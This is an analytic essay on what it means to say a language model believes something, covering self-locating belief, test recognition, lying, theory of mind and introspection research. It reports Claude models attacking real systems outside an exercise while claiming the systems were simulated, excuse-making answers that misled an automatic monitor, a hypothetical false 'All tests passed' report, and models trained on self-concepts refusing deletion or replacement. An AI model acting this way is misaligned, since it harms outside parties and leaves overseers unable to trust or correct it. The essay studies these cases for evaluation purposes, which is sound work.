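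Perry argues that we can't explain why he stopped if we replace "I" with a description of him. Believing that John Perry was making a mess would have stopped him only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which brings "I" back in. Seeing himself wouldn't have been enough either. If he had seen himself in a mirror at the end of the aisle without recognising himself, he would have believed, of the man in the mirror, that he was making a mess, and would have walked faster to catch him.

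Self-locating beliefs can also be about the time. A professor who knows that a meeting starts at noon may sit in his office until he realises that it starts *now*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* warns against taking "location" too narrowly, since Perry knew which supermarket he was in but not which of the shoppers he was.

A model can be in the same position. For example, it might learn from its training text that developers test assistants by asking them to run a fictional company called Northmere. It could then believe that conversations about Northmere are tests, and even that developers have tested its own network this way. Neither belief makes (2) true, because (2) requires the model to believe that its current conversation is a test.

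Some philosophers deny that these cases reveal a special kind of belief. *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* quotes Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's verdict that "the entire topic is an illusion", and calls Perry's reply to them devastating. The sceptics argue, among other things, that Perry in the supermarket is just like Lois Lane, who fails to connect Clark Kent with Superman. The comparison is fair, though limited. But whichever side is right, an evaluator has to find out whether a model has made the connection, because the model's behaviour depends on it.

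### Is every belief a belief about oneself?

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know exactly which possible world they live in. If a proposition is a set of possible worlds, they therefore know every true proposition. One god lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis concluded that they lack a belief whose object is a property. If the god on the tallest mountain found out where he was, he would self-ascribe the property of living there.

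Lewis then extended this to all beliefs. On his view, to believe that Paris is in France is to self-ascribe the property of living in a world where Paris is in France. This seems to revive the worry about belief reports, since even the belief in report (1) would require the model to ascribe something to itself.

Lewis treats believing something as ascribing a property to oneself, which doesn't require the model to think about its own beliefs. To believe that Paris is in France is to ascribe to oneself the property of living in a world where Paris is in France. That property has nothing to do with belief, and rivers and cats have it too. Lewis does write that anyone who believes a proposition "has a belief about himself", but his theory requires less self-representation than this suggests. What the subject believes is only the property, and the subject does the ascribing without being part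 of what is ascribed.

Lewis's definition of ascribing a property to something makes this clearer. In slightly simplified form:

A subject ascribes a property X to a thing Y under a relation Z if the subject bears Z to Y and to nothing else, and self-ascribes the property of bearing Z to exactly one thing, which has X.

For example, I ascribe honesty to the driver ahead if I self-ascribe the property of following exactly one driver, who is honest. People can ascribe a property to themselves under various relations, as Perry does when he watches the man in the mirror, but in self-ascription the relation is identity. Being identical to something that has X is the same as having X, so in this case the last part of the definition becomes "self-ascribes X". The definition doesn't mention any inner symbol for the self.

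Lewis thought that beliefs and desires are whatever states play the causal roles that common sense assigns to them, and self-ascribing a property consists in being in such a state. He discusses Quine's example of a cat that is running from a dog and wants to get onto a roof. There might be a world with two such cats, one on a roof and the other in a dog's jaws, so to say what Quine's cat wants, we have to specify which cat it would be. But the cat only has to be in a state that sends it up to the roof, and it doesn't need a concept of itself for that.

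### Can a property be true?

Soames, in *Critique of Two Views*, criticises the idea that we believe properties. His main target is a version by the philosopher Jeff Speaks, but his objection bears on Lewis too. He starts from a principle that is hard to deny:

> A's belief is true if and only if what A believes is true.

If someone thinks "I am in danger", and what they believe is the property of being in danger, the principle doesn't apply, because that property is true *of* some people and not of others but isn't itself true or false. Speaks therefore has to treat self-locating belief as a different attitude from ordinary belief.

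Lewis would give up the principle. He discusses Heimson, a madman who believes that he is the philosopher David Hume. Heimson's head could match Hume's in every way that matters to what he believes. Lewis wanted to say that in that case the two men believe the same thing, Hume truly and Heimson falsely.

Perry keeps both the principle and the likeness between the two men by distinguishing the state a believer is in from what the believer believes. Everyone who thinks "I am making a mess" is in the same belief state, which is why they all look in their carts. But each believes something different, because each belief is about a different person. Lewis accepted that Perry's account works as well as his own, and objected only that it is more complicated.

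Suppose one network is having two conversations, only one of which is a test, and it writes "This is a test" in both. On Perry's view, both conversations involve the same belief state, but the model believes something true in one and something false in the other. The extra complication is useful because an evaluator can look for a single kind of state in the network and still judge separately whether each belief is true.

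Soames's own theory implies that anyone who believes "I am in danger" also believes, of the person they are, that this person is in danger, but not the other way round. This fits the mirror case. So evidence that a model has the weaker belief, about a model that happens to be itself, doesn't establish (2).

### Responding to one's situation without representing oneself

Perry's "Thought without Representation" (1986) gives a reason to think that (2) may require even less than a thought containing "I". Perry imagines the people of Z-land, who never travel, never hear from anyone elsewhere and have no name for the place where they live. When one of them says "It is raining", the others shut their windows. Whether the remark is true depends only on the weather in Z-land. But the Z-landers don't need a way of thinking about Z-land, because all the rain they hear about and all the windows they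 shut are there.

Likewise, an animal that sees a branch coming towards it can duck without thinking "towards *me*", because it only ever sees from where it is and can only move its own head.

This would change if the Z-landers got a telephone. Once they could hear about rain in other places, they would need some way to mark which reports were about their own weather. Otherwise, they would shut their windows whenever they heard of rain anywhere.

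A model that only ever handled one conversation at a time, and took every sign of testing to be about that conversation, would be like a Z-lander without a telephone. Signs of a test could put it in a state that changes how it answers. We could then truly report that it believes it is being tested, even though the model has no separate way of representing what the second "it" refers to. We need that pronoun because we have to distinguish this model from others.

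Today's assistants also read conversations other than their own. Users paste in other people's conversations, and developers use models to grade the transcripts of other models. An assistant that reads "You are now being tested" in a transcript it has to summarise should not conclude that its own conversation is a test. To avoid that mistake reliably, it must somehow keep its own situation separate from the one in the text, but it doesn't need the concept of belief to do so.

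### Recognising a test from a transcript

Many studies of evaluation awareness measure how well models can tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 transcripts of models at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Some were chats and others were longer coding sessions. They showed each transcript to a model, the judge, and asked it several questions about whether the conversation came from an evaluation. A transcript's score was the share of these questions that the judge answered in favour of an evaluation:

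score = (answers for "evaluation") ÷ (questions asked)

If a judge gave that answer to four questions out of five, the transcript scored 0.8.

The wording that worked best for one judge could work badly for another. Li and colleagues therefore assembled 20 questions, four of them from an earlier study. For each judge, they chose the set of up to five questions that best separated evaluation transcripts from real conversations in a fifth of the data. They calculated how likely a randomly chosen evaluation was to score higher than a randomly chosen real conversation, a measure on which guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 judges ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family did best.

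Models can clearly recognise many tests, but this measure concerns the transcript the judge is given, not the judge's own situation, even when the transcript comes from an earlier run of the same model. The judge is like someone who reads in a newspaper that a shopper is spilling sugar. When a judge correctly answers that a transcript comes from real use, the judge itself is being tested, so the correct answer about its own situation would be the opposite.

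The scores also depended on style. In a separate comparison, which model had produced a real conversation accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variation in the scores, though it should have made no difference. All the judges rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Li and colleagues say their results measure a capability, and that whether models consider and act on the possibility that they are being tested is a separate question.

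That capability is still relevant to (2), since a model that can't tell tests from real use is unlikely to have many true beliefs about which one it is in. To infer the belief from the capability, researchers have to show that the model applies the capability to its own conversation. Li and colleagues cite several experiments that come closer to showing this. In these experiments, researchers altered the activations associated with awareness of testing, and the model's behaviour changed on safety-relevant tasks.

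Probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations, have the same trouble with style. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) studies probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and concludes that unless researchers control for prompt layout, a probe may be detecting the layout instead of the model's view of its situation. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) makes a related criticism of studies that compare models by their probe scores. It reports that a direction built to carry no information about evaluation still recovered much of each published score. Both papers criticize the measurements, and neither shows that models have no beliefs about being tested.

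Even a model's remarks about its own conversation need careful reading. The grading instructions in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* distinguish between thinking that a question comes from a test and thinking that the user is testing the model, and they tell the grader not to infer either from the other. This is sensible because a student may paste in an exam question to get help with revision, and the model can recognise the question without thinking that anyone is testing it.

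### What did Claude believe about the systems it attacked?

"An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents", published in September 2026 by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, describes four cases in which the company's models broke into real computer systems. Each model was doing a security exercise to find hidden information on a fictional company's computers. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error gave the models access to the internet.

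Anthropic first described three of the cases in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic thought then that Claude had attacked real targets because Claude believed they were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

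At least three reports could be true of a model in this situation:

(D) The model believed that the systems were simulated.

(E) The model had no belief about whether the systems were real.

(F) The model believed that the systems were real, or might well be, and attacked them anyway.

The evaluators can't decide between these by reading what the model wrote. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. A model that believed this would write it, but a model that was making excuses might write it too. Asking the model doesn't reliably detect (E) either, because the question "Are you connected to the real internet?" may lead it to form an opinion it didn't have before. Anthropic found that the answers changed with the wording of the question.

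Anthropic showed fresh runs of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during the incident, one output per run. These runs judged that 79 per cent of the outputs came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said so about only 1 per cent. It had treated 72 per cent as part of the simulation and had not raised the question for the rest. So the model could recognise the evidence, but had not concluded from it that it was itself acting on real systems. This counts against the idea that it was unable to tell real systems from simulated ones, but not against (D), since people also fail to draw conclusions about themselves that they would draw at once about a stranger.

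A better way to separate the reports is to change the evidence and see whether the model acts differently. If (D) is true, showing the model that the systems are real should make it stop, provided that it wouldn't knowingly attack real ones. If (F) is true, it should carry on. Anthropic did this by replaying the incidents from chosen points with edited text:

| Model | What the researchers added | What happened in the replays |
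|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | It said they might be real in 88 per cent of replays instead of about 11, but went beyond the exercise just as often, in about 45 per cent |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the system was real | It never carried out its plan by the original route, though in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so |
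| Unreleased research model | A sentence in its own reasoning saying the situation was real | It stopped every time, compared with 5.5 per cent of replays without the sentence |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | It acted against the company in about 67 per cent of replays, compared with 69 per cent before |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | The rate fell to about 23 per cent, mostly for merely reading pages |

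Mythos 5's results rule out the simplest version of each report. The explicit line stopped the model, so it was not wholly indifferent to whether the systems were real. The weaker signs affected what it said but not what it did, although they should have affected both if it had been sincerely attending to the question.

Part of the difficulty is that (D) and (F) can both be true when belief comes in degrees. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that a gun is unloaded believes it is unloaded, but is still reckless to fire it at a friend. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, it answered 5 per cent. Asked why it was going ahead in that case, it called the figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent. Anthropic asked why it was going ahead whenever it admitted some chance of real harm. Mythos 5 withdrew the admission 56 per cent of the time, and stopped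 or scaled back its actions only 7 per cent of the time.

Anthropic infers that at least one of two contradictory answers cannot be an honest report of the model's beliefs. This doesn't follow, because the model's beliefs can change between one answer and the next. The changed answer is still suspicious, because the follow-up question contained no evidence about the systems and only made the first answer inconvenient.

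The model's answers also depend on when it is asked. Anthropic paused the record of the incident at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect anything real. Shortly after Mythos 5 settled on its plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88 per cent of its answers. The figure later fell to almost zero and stayed there while the model carried out the plan. It rose again to about 40 per cent after software condensed the earlier part of the record to save space. "The model believed that the systems were simulated" may therefore be true of one part of the run and doubtful of another, so evaluators should say which part they mean.

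Some evidence also supports (E). When Anthropic added a reminder to keep to the systems named in the task, Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40 per cent if it came three steps earlier. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Much of its behaviour seems to have come from continuing what it was already doing rather than from any view about what was real. Anthropic also notes that many of its training environments are simulations, which may make its models too ready to conclude that they are in one. A model that had only ever acted in simulations could behave as if everything were simulated without representing that it was, much as the Z-landers do with Z-land. But Mythos 5 wrote about simulations constantly, so this cannot fully explain its behaviour.

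Anthropic also looked for hidden doubts in the model's activations, using a tool that describes activations in English. Mythos 5 had explicitly called its surroundings simulated for 234 actions, and for 44 of these the tool produced a description suggesting that the surroundings were real. This would favour (F), but the tool's descriptions are sometimes made up, and Anthropic regards the result as weak.

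The other two models in the table need different reports. The research model tested at length whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a replica. It read the evidence with a bias, counting 31 per cent of it as signs of a real system, while fresh runs counted 66 per cent. But it stopped attacking once it recognised the name of a real company, and it never stopped in replays with a made-up name, so (D) is the best report of most of its run.

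For Opus 4.7, (D) is false. It wrote that the website was real, and when asked follow-up questions it repeated this 89 per cent of the time. It also answered 75 per cent of the time that it had permission, apparently because the real company had almost the same name as the fictional one. Its behavior changed in response to the notice about access but not the evidence that the company was real, so it was guided by an assumption about permission. "Assumption" is a better word than "belief" because the model hardly ever mentioned permission in its reasoning. When Anthropic asked who had given this permission, it always acknowledged that nobody had.

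None of these reports requires the model to think about its own beliefs. A model can believe "this is a simulation", or fail to believe it, without having the concept of belief. The claim that Mythos 5 *knew* it was making excuses is different, because the model would have to represent its own reasoning as a pretext. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware that it was making excuses.

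A model's account of its situation can mislead a monitor that accepts it. Anthropic tested an automatic monitor, itself a Claude model, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when the model's reasoning was left out, but only about 1 per cent when it was included, because the reasoning described a simulation and the monitor concluded that no one was at risk.

### Lying and deceiving

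If Mythos 5 did doubt that its surroundings were simulated, was it lying when it said they were, or trying to deceive someone? Many people use these words interchangeably, but they require different things of the speaker:

A speaker lies if they tell someone that P while believing that P is false. A speaker tries to deceive someone if the speaker intends that person to believe something the speaker believes is false.

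Suppose an assistant that believes Paris is the capital of France tells a user that the capital is Lyon. By the first definition, that belief and that statement are enough to make it a lie. The belief is about cities, and the definition doesn't mention what the user believes or what the assistant wants the user to believe. MASK counts lies in roughly this way.

By the second definition, the assistant is trying to deceive the user only if it intends *the user to believe that Lyon is the capital*. The content of that intention includes a belief, as in (3), so an assistant that couldn't represent anyone as believing anything couldn't have the intention. The assistant therefore needs a concept of belief to attempt deception, but may not need one to lie.

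Lying and trying to deceive can each happen without the other. Philosophers often discuss a frightened witness who denies in court what everyone knows the witness saw. The witness is lying, but doesn't expect or intend to deceive anyone. Conversely, an assistant that has deleted a file can answer a question about it with "I don't see it in the folder". This is true, but the assistant is trying to deceive if it says this to make the user think the file was never there.

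The first definition has two complications. Some philosophers say that a lie must also be an attempt to deceive, which would mean that lying requires everything deceiving does. They have to deny that the frightened witness is lying, which is hard to accept. The second complication is what counts as telling someone something. The philosopher Paul Grice held that to mean something by an utterance is to intend it to affect an audience, partly through the audience's recognising that intention. If telling requires this, even a lie about Lyon involves a thought about the user's mind, but not if telling requires only a statement in a language both sides use. Evaluators who count lies can leave this question open as long as they don't describe their results as counts of deception.

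Causing a false belief isn't enough for deception either. Some plovers drag a wing as if it were broken, and foxes follow them away from the nest. The bird may be trying only to change where the fox goes, not what it thinks. An assistant might similarly learn to write "All tests passed" because users then stop asking for changes. It would regularly mislead people, and its developers would have good reason to correct it, but it need not have any view about what users believe.

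An evaluator can tell these cases apart by varying what the user already knows. Suppose the user has seen the list of failed tests and says so. An assistant that wants the user to believe that the tests passed should change its story, perhaps by claiming that the list is out of date. An assistant that has only learned to write the sentence will probably write it again. If the assistant adjusts what it says to many variations in what the user knows or mistakenly believes, that is good evidence for (3). It is also good evidence for the intention if the adjustments all serve to keep the user from knowing that the tests failed.

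Anthropic has one result of roughly this kind. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real harm in 13 per cent of its answers to an ordinary follow-up question, and in 27 per cent when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. This suggests that the model held something back from its readers. But the word "private" could also prompt a franker style because people write more frankly in private, even if the model doesn't represent what any operator believes. A better experiment would keep the same reader and vary what that reader already knows. If Mythos 5 became franker only with operators who already knew that the systems were real, its answers would be much harder to explain without supposing that it tracked what they believed.

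## Testing whether a model has the concept of belief and access to its own beliefs

An evaluator can normally report that a model believes Paris is in France without checking whether it understands what a belief is. The evaluator does have to check if they accept Davidson's argument that every believer has the concept of belief, or if they want to make a report such as (3), "The model believes that the user believes that P", or (4), "The model believes that it believes that P". They also have to check if they plan to use what the model says about itself as evidence.

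Situation (3) requires a model to attribute beliefs to others, and situation (4) requires it to apply the concept of belief to itself. But a model that applies the concept to itself may still report its beliefs unreliably. For example, it may write "I believe the file is missing" only because assistants often write such things. Its report is evidence of its beliefs only if the report depends on them, so that the model would have written something else if it had believed something else. Introspection experiments try to establish this dependence.

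### False-belief stories

To test whether models can attribute beliefs to others, researchers usually use variations on the Sally test. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier experiment of this kind on 41 models that anyone can download. In a typical passage, John puts a book in a box and someone else moves it to a basket, either while John is there or while he is away. The passage breaks off before its last word, at "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the". The 192 passages mentioned the containers in different orders, so that a model couldn't succeed just by repeating the one mentioned last.

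The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the two containers:

log odds = log P(box) − log P(basket)

Positive log odds mean that the model gives the box, where John left the book, a higher probability than the basket. Trott and colleagues counted a model as sensitive to what John knows if its log odds were reliably higher when John had been away. Fourteen of the 41 models met this standard. It is lenient, because a model could favour the basket in every passage and still pass, as long as it did so less strongly when John had been away. On average, the models favoured the right container 56.4 per cent of the time, a little better than guessing, and the best model did so 74.5 per cent of the time. The 613 people in the original experiment, who each completed one passage, scored 82.7 per cent. The models' accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase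 in size.

A model can also get some of the right answers from the wording alone. Both people and models were more likely to choose the box after "thinks" than after "looks for". Writers often use "thinks" about people who are mistaken, so a model could learn to associate the word with mistakes without working out what John saw. The wording affected people about as much as it affected a typical model. But whether John had been present affected people much more than it affected any of the models, so people were probably not relying only on patterns in language.

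The sample didn't include the leading commercial models, some of which do much better. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 gave almost 100 per cent probability to the place that fitted a character's false belief. Human adults rated the object's true location 11 percentage points more likely if they knew it was there, but GPT-5 showed no such bias. GPT-5 also scored about 25 percentage points higher than people on the false-belief tasks in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), although Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower.

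Models do less well when they have to use what they know about a character. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (2026) asked them to predict what characters would do, given what those characters knew. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61 and people scored 0.92, while most models scored little better than chance. The models did consider what the characters knew when they reasoned, but more reasoning brought no clear improvement. In *OmniToM* (2026), some models answered every question about a story correctly, yet when describing the characters' beliefs, they said a character knew about an event that happened in that character's absence. A model may also recognise the puzzle, and *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found models writing in their reasoning that "this is a classic example of a false belief test".

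These failures resemble those Fenici describes in children under four, who can say what someone believes without realizing that the belief helps predict what that person will do. So a model that passes the standard stories has probably learned to keep track of where John thinks the book is. An evaluator who wants to rely on (3) should also check that the model can predict what John will do in unfamiliar situations.

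It is less clear whether a model needs an explicit representation of belief to infer what a speaker believes. In *Are explicit belief representations necessary?*, Pan and Bergen (2025) compared language models with a program that reasons about probabilities and explicitly represents speakers' beliefs. They studied inferences like the one from "Does Mary know that the shop is shut?" to the conclusion that the speaker thinks it is shut. Some language models responded to the same factors as people, but the program matched people's judgements better. Pan and Bergen conclude that making these inferences as people do might require explicit representations of belief. But the comparison doesn't show that the language models lacked them, because a model can develop representations in training that nobody built into it.

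*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* examines the internal workings of models that solve its stories about painters. The models use the same internal slot for a colour whether the question is about the real object or a character's belief, and keep the two apart by how they route information. They also use this slot for beliefs about beliefs. This is roughly what redeployment predicts, since a model that thinks about someone's belief reuses what it uses to think about the world. But a shared slot for colours doesn't show that the model grasps that beliefs can be false.

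### "Do I believe that?"

In 2024, models often had more trouble with a belief the user had stated than with John's, even though they didn't have to infer the user's belief. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur et al., 2024) tested 15 models with questions in which a user stated a belief and then asked whether they held it. One user wrote, "I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis," and asked, in effect, "Do I believe that?" GPT-4o replied that this could not be determined.

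The models confirmed that users held the beliefs they stated 92.1 per cent of the time when the beliefs were true, but only 54.4 per cent of the time when they were false. For other people's false beliefs, the rate was 80.7 per cent. If the models had lacked the concept of belief, they should have had as much trouble with other people's false beliefs as with the user's. More likely, they interpreted the user as asking whether the claim was true.

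A follow-up, *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026), also describes the failure as the model checking the claim and letting the result override what the user said. It replaced "believe" with other expressions, 18 in all, and compared instructions that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking. Performance depended on the phrasing. A low score on such questions is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the concept of belief. A high score isn't strong evidence that a model has the concept, either, because a program could pass by checking whether the user had written the same claim twice.

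### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model can be right about itself without introspecting. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment by Comsa and Shanahan on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each word. After writing a sentence, a model could say what its temperature was. But a different model could judge the temperature just as well by reading the same text, so the correct answer was no evidence that the first model had special access to its own state.

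In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than another model could. They asked, for example, whether the next number it would give in a sequence would be even or odd, or what the second character of its answer would be. They trained Llama 70B on correct answers about itself, and trained GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, on the same answers about Llama. On new kinds of task, Llama predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did. Models needed a lot of training for this. Before training, GPT-4o's accuracy about itself was 32.6 per cent, about the same as always guessing the most common answer. Training on 30,000 examples raised it to 49.4 per cent. The models also failed to predict long or complicated behaviour, such as writing a story.

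Llama could have got these results by working out its answer to the original question and then checking whether that answer was even. Binder and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves and call it self-simulation. It is a kind of special access, because GPT-4o doesn't have Llama's network, but it doesn't require Llama to represent any of its own states.

A similar method would work for beliefs. To answer "Do you believe that Paris is in France?", a model could consider whether Paris is in France and say yes if it judges that it is. Its reports would be reliable as long as it judged the matter the same way when answering as when acting. On Peacocke's account, being disposed to move from "P" to "I believe that P" is part of having the concept of belief, so this method is not an inferior substitute. But a model could also follow it merely as a rule for when to write "I believe", so establishing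 (4) would require evidence that the model understands that its belief might be false.

Binder and colleagues' comparison has another weakness. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, and Llama may predict itself better only because it resembles itself more than GPT-4o does. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, dealt with this by including near-twins, models that differed only in the random numbers with which their training began. They gave 21 models pairs of sentences in which one was grammatical and the other was not, and measured each model's preference directly:

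preference = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

The models also had to judge which sentence was better English. If a model can introspect on its own preferences, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. A model's answers predicted the probabilities of similar models well, but they predicted its own no better.

This is good evidence that these models had no special access to the probabilities, though people can't report how readily each word comes to mind either. The evidence about beliefs is weaker, because a sentence's probability depends on how common its words are as well as on its grammar. A model that calls an improbable sentence grammatical may be right and also be reporting exactly what it believes.

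More recent results conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models did, even when those models were stronger. But the other models came from different families, so the advantage may again be due to similarity. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) mentions a model that stated, "The code I write is insecure," after researchers trained it on insecure code, although nobody had trained it to describe itself. But training a model to write like a careless programmer may also make it more likely to write what a candid careless programmer would say.

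In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models whether they would give in to pressure, lie or misuse a tool, then tested whether they did. The correlation between the models' answers and their behaviour was only 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items in advance. But answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general" predicted the models' behaviour about equally well, with a correlation of 0.28. Asking a model about itself mainly made its answers more flattering. This suggests that an assistant's claim that it would never lie to a user mostly reflects a view about assistants in general.

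### Injected thoughts

It is hard to check what a model says about its thoughts without an independent record of them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got round this by putting the thoughts there. Lindsey recorded a model's activations as it read a request to talk about bread, subtracted its average activations for other words, and so obtained a list of numbers **v** that represents bread. During a later conversation on another subject, Lindsey added it to the activations **h** at one layer:

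**h**′ = **h** + α**v**

The number α sets the strength of the injection. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject thoughts and asked whether it detected one. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before mentioning bread and then name the concept correctly. Reporting the thought first ensured that the model couldn't be relying on its own output to detect it.

Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models reported one. Injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. In another test, Lindsey made it appear that the model had answered a question with the word "bread". The model usually called the answer an accident, but accepted it as intended if Lindsey had injected the representation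 of bread beforehand.

Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate and to have an internal cause. The model must also represent the reported state as its own, as "a thought about bread" and not just as a tendency to say "bread". Lindsey grants that the experiments don't show this directly. A model might instead detect that something is unusual, say so, and then name whatever concept the injection makes it more likely to mention.

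*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald 2026) found signs that two large open models can detect that a concept has been injected without being able to identify it. In tests with 821 concepts, the Qwen model detected injections in up to 53.9 per cent of its coherent answers, depending on the layer, but never named the right concept in more than 13.9 per cent. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple". Even a vague view of the injected concept should have led to related mistakes, such as "toast" for "bread". At one of the settings where the model detected injections best, it also claimed 29 per cent of the time to feel that it had hands. Still, it claimed to detect an injection more often than it made this or any of the other absurd claims tested, so the injection wasn't just making it agreeable.

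Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they did not change the model's activations but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. When asked whether a concept had been injected into their activations, the models that could detect real injections often reported one in these trials too. When the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, Llama 3.1 70B did about as well as chance, and Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models respond to something unusual, not to injections specifically. They point out that a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number in it passed a threshold, without monitoring anything.

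The confusion about causes is a weaker objection than it may seem, because a model could be aware of its state and wrong about where the state came from, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who feels dizzy on a ship may not know whether the waves or the wine caused it, but still knows that they are dizzy. The threshold program is a better objection, because it shows that we can't tell from accurate reports alone whether a model represents its own state.

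Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, give a further reason to think the task is easy. They altered a model's activations while it read one of nine sentences, then asked it which sentence it was. Early in training, a probe could read the right answer from the activations 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model was right only 11.1 per cent of the time, no better than chance. By the end of training, the probe scored 99.1 per cent and the model 89.6 per cent. Even before training, when the model's weights were still random, the probe scored 37.2 per cent. The alteration leaves a trace that is easy to read, and training teaches the model to report it. Learning to report this kind of trace needn't help a model to report anything else about itself.

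A more promising approach is to look for the parts of the network that produce the reports. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found some parts that affect whether a model reports an alteration and others that affect where it says the alteration is. This strengthens the case that the reports depend on the model's internal state, but it doesn't yet show that the model represents that state as its own.

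None of these experiments is about belief in the ordinary sense. A model that correctly says it is thinking about bread hasn't said that it takes any claim about bread to be true. Someone can think about bread while believing, doubting or imagining that there is some in the kitchen.

### Predicting which answer will dominate

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing for access to beliefs. The researchers told a model, for example, that the capital of France is New York, then asked it "What is the capital of France?" They took the model's activations at many points in its reasoning, inserted them into a fresh run of the same model and had it describe what the activations represented. The more often "Paris" came up in these descriptions, the higher Paris scored on a measure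 they call belief dominance. Belief dominance affects the model's answers, since strengthening the representation of one answer usually moved the model towards giving it.

Next, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues sorted the scores into low, middle and high. They showed each model 30 questions with their labels, without explaining what the labels meant, and then asked it to label new questions. The models were right 42 to 54 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected from guessing. The researchers took this to suggest that the models have some access to their own internal states.

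Singh and colleagues repeated the task with probes that couldn't have had such access. The probes received only the network's initial encoding of two words, such as "France" and "Rome", from before the network had processed them in a sentence.

| Model and answer scored | Model's accuracy | Probes that saw two words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, true answer | 0.46 | 0.49 to 0.50 |
| Llama, false answer | 0.54 | 0.55 to 0.57 |
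| Gemma, true answer | 0.48 | 0.55 to 0.57 |
| Gemma, false answer | 0.42 | 0.48 to 0.50 |

The probes may have learned from many more than 30 examples, so the table doesn't show that they were better at the task. It does show that a model could do this well without using its own states, perhaps because the answers to questions about well-known places tend to dominate.

Two other results support Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. Each model predicted its own scores better than the other model's where the two differed. When they injected a representation of the false answer, the share of cases in which Gemma predicted a high score for itself rose from 17 to 47 per cent, while an unrelated injection made little difference. Singh and colleagues reply that the injection could simply have changed the input to the same guess. A model that guesses from how prominent the words are will give Rome a higher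 score if the injection makes Rome seem more prominent. This explains the injection result well, but less obviously explains why models predicted their own scores better. Each model's way of encoding words may, however, make its own scores easier to learn.

Calling the measured state a belief is also a problem. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues use the word for a representation that guides the model's response, whether or not the model takes anything to be true. A model explaining why New York is not the capital of France represents New York strongly. Even perfect predictions might therefore show only that the model can tell how strongly it represents New York.

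### Teaching a model what it is

Models can also learn about themselves by being told. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models to adopt different views of what "I" refers to: the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training), the program now running, its family of models, its goal or its preferences. For each view, they used 1,200 short dialogues that described what the model was and when it would cease to exist. They removed anything that expressed a preference or said what the model should do.

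The training still affected the models' choices. A model that had learned to identify with its weights refused proposals to delete every copy of them 45 percentage points more often than before. A model that had learned to identify with its running process refused proposals to end that process 52 points more often. Hao and Ho also told the models about an identical copy running elsewhere. Models that identified with their weights said the copy was them in 70 per cent of answers, and mostly agreed to let it replace them. Models that identified with their running process never said the copy was them, and usually refused to be replaced.

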